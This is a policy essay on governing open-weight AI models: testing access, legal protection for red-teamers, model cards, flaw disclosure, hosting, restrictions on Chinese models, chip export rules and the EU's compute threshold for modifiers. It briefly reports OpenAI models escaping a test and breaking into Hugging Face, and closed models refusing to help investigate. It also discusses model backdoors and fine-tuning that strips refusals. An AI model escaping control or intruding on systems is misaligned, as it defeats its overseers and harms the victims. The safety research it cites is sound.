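Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets white-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, uses a stricter definition. It requires that a white-box investigator also have the training data, the training settings and the pipeline that produced the model, which people who download Llama do not get.

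The missing training data limit what even a skilled tester can conclude. A high score on a medical exam may reflect medical knowledge, or the exam may have been in the training data. If a model does badly on questions about viruses, the developer may have removed that material from the data, or later training may have taught the model to withhold it. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage word for word, which is good evidence that it was trained on the passage, but failing to get the passage doesn't rule that out.

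Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything, since training data can contain private or copyrighted text. Charnock and colleagues describe ways to give evaluators partial access. A developer can tell them what share of the data could help with weapons, or let them search the data under supervision without taking a copy. Supervised search seems more useful because evaluators can look for what the developer forgot to mention.

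### Who should do the testing

Publishing the weights lets anyone test a model without applying for access or meeting a deadline. It also makes results easier to check, because a second team can repeat a test on an identical file, whereas a company can change its hosted model between tests. Some outside testers have a stake in the results, though. They may work for a competitor, as the Anthropic researchers who tested GLM-5.3 did, or sell a product that fixes the problem they report. Undisclosed funding and results that nobody else can reproduce are warning signs. A bigger weakness is that no member of the public has a duty to test anything, so obscure derivatives may go untested even though famous models get plenty of attention.

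A developer can instead limit access to researchers it has vetted. This makes sense before release, or for versions too dangerous to release widely, but it lets the developer favour friendly researchers and exclude critics. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. If critics keep losing access, or if a programme runs for years without producing an unwelcome result, the researchers probably aren't independent. Vetting also favours people backed by a university or company. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 analysis from the researchers' advocacy project disclose.io, asks developers to publicly define "vetted" so that people without an institution can qualify.

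*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that accredited auditors see confidential records and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. It sets out four levels of assurance and would start frontier developers at the lowest, which matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet, according to the paper. Several of its authors work at organisations that test models for AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in more auditing as well as experience of it.

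The usual threat to an auditor's independence is that the audited company pays for the audit. The company can shop around for a lenient auditor, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. A change of auditors after a bad report is grounds for suspicion, as is an audit that relies only on tests the company chose.

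Legal rewards could make this worse. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the non-profit Fathom backed a California bill, SB 813, that would have set up voluntary third-party testing panels and given participating companies some legal protection. The bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom planned to try again. A certificate that protects a company in court is worth a lot of money, so the company has a strong reason to look for a lenient panel.

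State institutes can draw on classified information about threats, and they don't need the developer's fees. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would also give them a legal right to test. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release, but they would not have to hand over the training data. The 21 days are about 15 business days, which is less than the European code suggests.

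It also fits open weights badly. A developer that skipped this step would have seven days after a warning to avoid enforcement. Part of what it would have to do is withdraw the model from commerce, which is impossible once people have copied the weights. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by that person" remained available, but a developer could argue that it no longer controls the copies.

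Governments have their own interests, so a government institute may go easy on domestic companies, and a spy agency that finds a useful flaw may prefer to keep it secret. Outsiders might notice if the institute publishes critical reports only about foreign models, or stops publishing. The Senate bill would open an NSA test-bed to independent experts, but it would let the agency limit what they publish to protect classified information and companies' proprietary information. A company could try to use the protection for proprietary information to suppress an embarrassing result.

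Paying an accredited auditor to repeat tests that anybody can run on an open-weight model adds little. Auditors would be more useful for checking the data and internal records, which stay private after release. State institutes are better placed to test for weapons capabilities, and should do so before the weights are public.

### The legal risks of good-faith testing

Someone who tests a downloaded model on their own computer faces fairly little legal risk in the United States, though the licence still applies. They aren't breaking into another person's machine, there is usually no digital lock to bypass, and they have no account that the developer could close. The risk grows when they test a company's hosted service, or a product that somebody else has built on the same weights.

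Terms of use are the first obstacle to outside testing of closed models. The Federation of American Scientists has complained that companies forbid researchers from testing whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could be jailbroken in ways that threaten national security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

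Breaking the terms can also raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research. But the policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, as *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out, and it doesn't stop companies from suing.

Another law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans people from bypassing technical protection on copyrighted works. It has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, but testing a model for bias isn't clearly security research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that officials rejected a petition to exempt research into bias in generative AI. However, they clarified that common research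 techniques don't violate section 1201, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Alger warned in Security Magazine that other techniques might. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office said in October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That would extend the security research exemption until October 2030.

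Companies can lower the risk by promising not to sue. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* contains a fairly typical version of this promise.

- **No legal action.** The company won't sue over "accidental, good-faith violations" of the policy, and it names both the hacking law and the copyright law. But it defines good faith as including compliance with the policy, so read literally, a good-faith violation is impossible. A court would probably be more generous, but a nervous researcher may not want to find out.
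- **Waiver of terms.** The company waives its terms of service only as far as necessary "to disclose issues". It says elsewhere that it considers research under the policy authorised, but this clause covers reporting a flaw more clearly than the testing needed to find it.
- **Lawsuits by others.** If a third party sues, the company will take reasonable steps to make it known that the research was authorised. It doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer, and it can't bind a prosecutor.
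- **Confidentiality.** Researchers must keep findings secret until they and the company have agreed on disclosure. The clause sets no deadline, so a company that never agrees could delay publication for a long time.
- **Scope.** The policy covers the company's systems, services and infrastructure. It excludes "model safety issues", for which it gives a separate email address, and services run by third parties.

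The last clause matters most for open weights. Under the policy, the company promises nothing to a researcher who finds that a prompt makes its Inkling model help with a weapon, whether the researcher used the company's own service or another host's.

Others have proposed broader protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asked companies not to sue good-faith researchers and to stop closing their accounts. It also objected that Meta and Anthropic had kept the "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that HackerOne, a security company, launched a standard promise in January 2026 that other companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, the promise is also meant to protect research on AI safety and unintended behaviour, which would fill the gap in the Thinking Machines policy.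 However, it only helps with companies that sign up. Brundage and colleagues propose that both governments and developers protect testers who follow established good practice.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examined ten state bills on frontier AI, four of which had become law, and found no protection for good-faith researchers in any of them. The bills regulate developers, so they don't make testing illegal, but they may encourage companies to refuse requests that look like hacking. Connecticut's law at least defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes testing done with the owner's permission. The analysis suggests adding a sentence to each bill saying that developers needn't restrict authorised security research. Adding it would take legislators almost no effort, and a company's lawyers could cite it when they allow such work.

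### What model cards tell people downstream

Most people who build on an open-weight model never test it thoroughly. They rely on the model card, a document published with the weights that is supposed to describe what the model does and where it fails. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had some kind of card, 376 had fields about safety, and only 106 had a policy on acceptable use.

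Many of those 376 cards offer little that a deployer could use. A card may include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying what the developer tested, which attacks worked or how often. The researchers also searched the cards for words connected with particular risks, and found information security in 288, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256, and harmful bias in 183. These counts include passing mentions as well as careful tests, so the real coverage is probably worse.

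Popular models didn't have noticeably better model cards. The number of safety keywords in a card depended mostly on the developer, with Meta and Google using more and Alibaba's Qwen fewer. If deployers were demanding good safety information, the most-downloaded models should have had more of it.

Cards also tend to omit which other models were used to train a model. Developers often train one model on another's answers, or use another model to rate answers during training, and the new model can pick up the other model's tendencies and mistakes. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would record these influences and describe how the model behaved under realistic misuse. Developers would still be describing their own products, so outsiders need to be able to check their claims.

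### Do warnings reach the people running copies?

Outsiders find problems in models, as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards showed. Supporters of open weights often argue that inspection by many outsiders makes a model safer. But a finding makes people safer only if those who run the model learn of it and act on it.

Reporting flaws in AI models is already difficult. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Organisations that receive a report don't pass it on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw that affects five companies' models has to tell all five. The team designed FLARE-AI to fix this with a single form that can send a report to several developers and databases.

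Not everyone agrees on what counts as a flaw, either. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines it as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under this definition, a vague model card is a problem for testers too, because a developer that never said what its model was for can dismiss almost any complaint.

Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it. This works less well for open weights, because the developer can publish a better version but can't make people switch to it. Users need to hear about the flaw to know they are at risk, but publishing the details also shows attackers how to exploit every copy that hasn't been replaced.

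Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how widely people use models that already carry public warnings. They studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, often because loading the file could run hidden code, and found 3,757 of them (22 per cent) named in public code across 5,040 software projects. One popular text classifier appeared in 449 projects and had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, the researchers found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

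This is discouraging, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones, so warnings may still have put many people off. A project can also name a model without running it, and the most frequently named one was a test file. On the other hand, these flaws are relatively easy to deal with, because a scanner can often detect them and a safer file format exists. A tendency to give dangerous medical advice is harder to detect and remove, so warnings about it will probably work less well.

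*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that a fine-tuned model is more vulnerable to hostile prompts designed for its base model than to those designed for unrelated models. A warning about Llama should therefore also go to people running models derived from it, many of whom may not know their model's origin. The paper proposes inferring ancestry from the models themselves, which would help where records are missing or wrong.

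*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests disclosure centres that would send reports to subscribers by topic. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Hospitals and software firms could also subscribe, and a centre with good records of which models were built from which could alert users of derivatives too. A firm would still receive no reports if it never subscribed, or if it bought a chatbot without asking which model it used.

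## Who may run a model

Someone can run an open-weight model on their own computer, on computers rented from a cloud company, or through a host that runs it for customers and sends back the answers. How much outsiders can see of what they do depends on whose computers they use. If the model is flawed, the people running it have to act on any warning about it.

### Who can see misuse, and who can stop it

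When someone runs a model on a private machine, the prompts and answers stay there. The developer can't see them, and neither can anyone else unless the police already have a reason to seize the computer. In a company, the employer can monitor how its staff use the model. Thomson Reuters runs a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This keeps confidential material in-house. But Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, notes that a firm running its own model has to handle access controls, monitoring and security repairs itself. It may also have no supplier to compensate it if the model's output causes harm.

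A cloud company rents out processors by the hour, and the customer installs the model. The company knows which account is paying, how many processors it uses and for how long, and can switch them off. It doesn't normally read the prompts, so it probably won't notice a customer asking about nerve agents, but it can act when a victim traces an attack to the company's computers.

A host that serves the model receives every prompt, so it has nearly as much control as OpenAI has over ChatGPT. But a host's ban is much less effective than OpenAI's, because someone banned by one host of Kimi K3 can take the same prompts to another. Hosts also compete for customers, some of whom want a service that keeps no logs.

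Who can see users' data depends more on who runs a model than on where it came from. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, but Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved providers based in the US. Airbnb and its provider can see what a traveller types, but Alibaba shouldn't be able to.

### How much hardware it takes

Memory is usually the main obstacle to running a model. To answer quickly, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory, so the minimum memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Developers often publish weights at two bytes each. People can compress them to one byte or half a byte (quantisation), but this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

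Some models have 8 billion weights, while Inkling, the Thinking Machines model, has 975 billion. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory.

| | 2 bytes per weight | 1 byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Inkling, 975 billion weights | 1,950 GB | 975 GB | 488 GB |
| H100s needed just to hold Inkling | 25 | 13 | 7 |

The small model fits on an ordinary laptop once compressed. Compressed to half a byte per weight, Inkling fits on one server with eight H100 processors, which leaves about 150 gigabytes of memory for the text it is processing. Those eight processors cost $200,000 at the $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues assumed. Without compression, Inkling needs four such servers, or $800,000 of processors.

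Nearly anyone can run a small model in private, but running one of Inkling's size in private is mostly limited to companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals. Few people need to own the hardware, though. If a processor rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, and hosts lower the price further by sharing one copy of the model among many customers. Hardware costs therefore limit private use more than they limit use overall.

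People who can accept slower output can also use less powerful hardware. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Beam, an American open-weight model, has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time. At half a byte per weight, Beam takes up about 250 gigabytes, which fits in the ordinary memory of a large workstation. Producing each token means reading about 11.5 gigabytes of weights, so a machine that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most nine tokens a second. This is fast enough for a conversation but too slow for a program that has to work through thousands of files.

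The barrier also gets lower every year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The best open-weight models have meanwhile grown and remain expensive to run. A rule that relies on hardware to keep a dangerous capability out of private hands will probably work for a few years at most.

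### Conditions on running a model

The simplest policy is to let anyone run a model without conditions. Researchers, small firms and people with secrets to protect gain the most from this. The drawback is that some misuse will go unnoticed until it hurts someone. For small models on private computers there is little alternative, since enforcing any condition would mean searching those computers.

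A government could instead make hosts and cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. Hosts would then have an attacker's name on record and could warn each other about people they had banned. The checks would cost small hosts the most, and they would create records linking named people to what they asked the model. They would also shut out some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists in repressive countries. Criminals could evade the checks by using stolen identities, front companies, a host in a country without such checks, or a smaller model run at home. Customer checks therefore make most sense for models that are both dangerous and too big for most people to run themselves. A name alone doesn't show what a customer is doing, so hosts would also have to look for signs of abuse.

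Licences can limit the purpose for which people run a model, or the size of the company running it. Cooley lists restrictions on commercial use, on volume and on using a model to build a competitor. Size limits let a developer charge its largest rivals while everyone else uses the model free. They don't prevent misuse, because fraudsters fall below thresholds like Meta's 700 million monthly users. Purpose limits deter companies worth suing, but they mean every firm needs a lawyer to read every licence. Private users can ignore these limits, and a law-abiding firm can choose a model with looser terms.

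Governments can also restrict what their own agencies run. This is the easiest limit to enforce, because the state is the customer and can write it into contracts. Zhou describes two American proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October 2026. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten named Chinese companies, and derivatives of those models.

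Agencies would lose some cheap and useful tools. AsiaOne reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Contractors might also drop Chinese models everywhere rather than maintain two versions of a product. Sellers could get around such a limit by selling a derivative under a new name, which the Senate text tries to prevent by covering models "substantially derived" from a banned one, including through training on its output. That could include some American models. Thinking Machines built Inkling from scratch in America, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that it used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Moonshot is on the Senate's list. Whether Inkling would count depends on what "substantially" means, and an official buying software may have no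 way to tell.

### Should American firms be free to use Chinese models?

Parts of the Trump administration wanted to go further well before the public argument of July 2026. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered four plans in 2025:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.
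- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese labs.
- An executive order would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four. Interest revived after Kimi K3 launched. On 24 July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, but by mid-October the administration hadn't done so. The White House's August framework for testing models was voluntary, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that it explicitly left released open models unrestricted. As of 20 November, the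 US had not restricted private companies' use of Chinese models. Two House committee chairs were investigating this use and had written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built one of its models on Kimi.

The Entity List might not have achieved much anyway. It governs what Americans send to a listed company, and a firm can download a model without sending the company anything. Americans could still download Z.ai's models after Commerce listed the company in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. A listing would mostly deter use by making companies' lawyers more cautious.

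Dario Amodei replied that a ban would restrict law-abiding firms and not criminals, which seems right as an argument about misuse. A ban might even make misuse slightly harder to catch, because American hosts would have to drop the models and their criminal customers would move to foreign hosts, where American police have less power. Amodei also conceded that a ban would protect Anthropic and other American AI companies from competition, so Anthropic was arguing against its own short-term interest.

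But many supporters of restrictions worry instead that American firms will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, or that the models contain backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that risks remain even when US companies run the models on their own infrastructure. He has a point, since a model that writes a bank's software could in principle insert a flaw without sending any data to China. The reply about criminals doesn't address this risk. But the risk is a stronger reason to test models before using them in sensitive systems, and to limit public-sector use, than to stop Airbnb from using a Chinese model to answer questions about refunds.

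The 2025 hosting plan was the most interesting of the four because it put the burden on the companies with the most control over how people use the model. Its weakness was that it required hosts to guarantee the model had no hidden behaviour. Nobody can yet prove that about a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so a cautious host would have treated the order as a ban. A duty to run specified tests and monitor for abuse would have been more workable.

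A ban on Chinese models would also be expensive. Companies use them because they are cheap and good enough, and in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, an AI marketplace, were Chinese. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares bans to the tariffs that keep cheap Chinese electric cars out of America.

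By November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne describes this as a way to "name and shame" them without a new restriction. Disclosure would cost companies little, and customers may reasonably want the information. It would be more useful if companies also had to name the exact model and say who runs it, for American models as well as Chinese ones. People could then tell whether their data leave the country and whether a warning about a model applies to them.

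### The November rule on chips

The US government did act on computing power, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns overseas data centres that rent out computers containing advanced American chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau, which runs US export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet wasn't an export. So a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could legally rent them in Malaysia.

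Now exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers.

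This rule is a narrow customer check. With 760 H100s, a Chinese company could still run about 95 compressed copies of Inkling, so the rule mainly restricts training and large-scale services. It doesn't stop an American host from serving Kimi to Americans, or anyone from running Kimi at home. It may encourage Chinese developers to publish weights, because a company without enough chips to serve its own model can let foreign hosts do it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power.

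The second part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks smugglers might divert them. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Brazilian university that wants to run a trillion-weight model on its own server therefore depends on an American licence, while an American cloud company can import the same server without one and rent it to the university.

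### The case for sovereignty

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open-weight models are one of the few ways poorer countries can control the AI they use. He cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the processors AI needs. Elsewhere, an institution usually has to run a smaller model on its own servers or send its data abroad.

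The US government's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Mythos made dependence on a foreign provider a concrete worry. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies would conclude that they shouldn't build their future on American AI. A ministry that had built its tax help line on a downloaded model would have been safe from such an order. Companies can have the same worry about their suppliers. Closed models refused to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

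Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards tools that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey suggests that staff often get around such bans, but it is weak evidence about dangerous misuse. Gomes proposes building monitoring into chips so that they can report what kind of work they are doing. This is the only condition that would cover private machines. However, it would miss every chip already sold and require people to accept surveillance inside their own computers.

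Free weights don't make a country independent, as Gomes admits, because running somebody else's model doesn't teach it to train one. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the products around them and profit from the dependence. She may be right about the strategy, but a country that downloads a model can keep running that version whatever Beijing or Washington decides, and can move it to another supplier's computers, which it can't do with Claude or Gemini. The protection is strongest for models small enough to run on hardware the country already owns. The case for unrestricted local use of these models is very strong, since a ban would mostly burden the people who obey it.

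## Who may modify a model, and what duties follow

If an open-weight model writes clumsy Welsh or lacks information about the country's tax forms, a ministry that runs it on its own servers can train it further, because it has the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts such changes among the benefits of open weights, since proprietary developers might not prioritise smaller languages, regional needs or specialist professions. People also modify models to save money. A firm that only needs to sort insurance claims can train a small model for that job instead of paying to run a large one.

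Almost nobody objects to this kind of work. But a developer's safety tests cover the model it released, and a modified model may behave differently. People may rely on results that no longer apply if nobody has to test the new version. But if every modifier takes on all the developer's duties, even a school that fine-tunes a homework helper will need staff to handle compliance.

### Kinds of modification

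Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the ways of customising a model from light to heavy. The lightest leave the model's weights unchanged. A firm can write a system prompt, adjust how random the answers are, or have software search the firm's documents and add relevant passages to each question (retrieval-augmented generation). These methods can change a product a great deal without producing a derivative model.

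Fine-tuning changes the weights. The modifier can train the model on sample questions with good answers, or have people or another model rate its answers and train it to give more like the highly rated ones. A light fine-tune may use a hundred examples and take minutes. In the most extensive kind, a company continues the original training on trillions of tokens of new text.

Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. People also compress models or delete some of their weights. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) expect both changes to make a model less capable in most cases. They also point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them.

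### Losing safeguards by accident

Refusals are fairly easy to remove, even by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, which contained nothing meant to cause harm. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Both models became more willing to help with these requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples.

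Fine-tuning on a small number of harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test before they were fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, they complied with more than 52 per cent of the requests, even when the researchers used only the examples that pushed the weights least against the earlier safety training.

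A common explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of what the weights encode, and that training for a new task easily overwrites it. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this explanation but notes that other researchers dispute it, having found that safety and ability can't be separated so neatly.

Fine-tuning a model for medicine doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with general models. The UltraMedical fine-tunes were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a model's safety from the fact that it was fine-tuned for medicine.

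Fine-tuned models are hard to test for safety. According to *Lost in Refusal* (2026), earlier research found that harmless fine-tuning shifts safety unevenly across languages, so the ministry with the Welsh model should test it in both Welsh and English. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with nonsense, which automated judges score unreliably. Their conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe could change with the choice of test or judge. This is a good reason to distrust any single percentage, including the 52 above, but the general finding has held up across many models since 2023.

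Seth and colleagues argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. This seems right, although they work for a company that makes a tool for doing this. The original developer may not know that the derivative exists. One repair method repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects the refusals, which requires the fine-tuning data. Another patches the finished weights in seconds, using the original model as a reference, so a later user could do it. But that user first has to know that something is wrong, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations reusing other people's fine-tunes with incomplete information about how they were made.

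### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the organisation that develops a model and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, but guidelines from the European Commission (2025) do. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission treats it as an indicator of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

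The rule applies only when someone other than the developer modifies the model. If a developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. When a customer uses a developer's fine-tuning service, it may be unclear which of them counts as the modifier, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 6×10^24 in total, so the one-third threshold is 2×10^24. The table shows how some modifications would compare with that threshold. The costs assume that an H100 processor performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

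| Modification | Operations | Share of original training | Computing cost | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples of 500 tokens | 3×10^16 | 0.0000005% | 6 cents | No |
| Specialist fine-tune on 1.7 billion tokens | 10^21 | 0.017% | $2,100 | No |
| Retraining on 2 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^24 | 20% | $2.5 million | No |
| Retraining on 4 trillion tokens | 2.4×10^24 | 40% | $5 million | Yes |

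The specialist fine-tune would have to be 2,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Hardly any hospital, school or small firm will come near it.

Developers don't always publish how much computing they used to train a model. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, the amount of training above which the Act presumes systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the Commission's rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

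The example model is below 10^25, so unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic risk, its fallback line would be 3.3×10^22, 60 times lower than the line for someone who knows the true figure. A company that used 10^23 operations to modify the model would become a provider only if it couldn't find out or estimate the original total. A developer's secrecy can therefore leave its customers with extra duties, which gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the figure or estimate it from the number of weights and training tokens.

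For most models, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. But a modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The test for modifiers appears not to have changed since 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission's web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* still had the original text. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the test. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on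 them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

### What the line misses

Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing, so they fall below any threshold for a significant change. The first row of the table illustrates his point. If a hundred examples disrupted this model's refusals as badly as they did in the 2026 experiment, the change would cost six cents and fall below the threshold by a factor of about 67 million.

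The European Commission recognizes that few modifications will cross the threshold, and says the criterion is mainly meant for a future in which modifiers use more computing. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most people build on existing models without much regulation. The rule also has the advantage that a company can work out its position before it starts, without legal advice or laboratory tests. And since training a larger model on the same data takes more computing, a relative threshold treats people who modify small and large models alike.

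It is reasonable to impose duties about data when a modification uses a third of the computing that trained the original model. Someone who trains on three trillion new tokens has probably used a lot of other people's text and should explain where it came from. The same threshold works poorly for safety duties, because safety doesn't depend much on the size of the change.

For the most capable models, the Commission moves the duties to anyone who modifies a model heavily, on the ground that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes and allow for them in its own risk assessment. Neither party has a comparable duty for a model below the systemic-risk threshold.

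Several companies can also make a large change together without any of them crossing the threshold. Suppose one firm retrains the example model with 1.2×10^24 operations and a second firm does the same to the result. Together they use 40 per cent of the original computing, but each uses only 20 per cent. Hacker and Holweg report that a 2025 consultation draft would have partly addressed this by also making someone a provider if their modification took the combined total past 10^25 operations for the first time. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines has no such test.

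*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the guidelines do not clearly define "model", which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

### Judging by capability, purpose or risk

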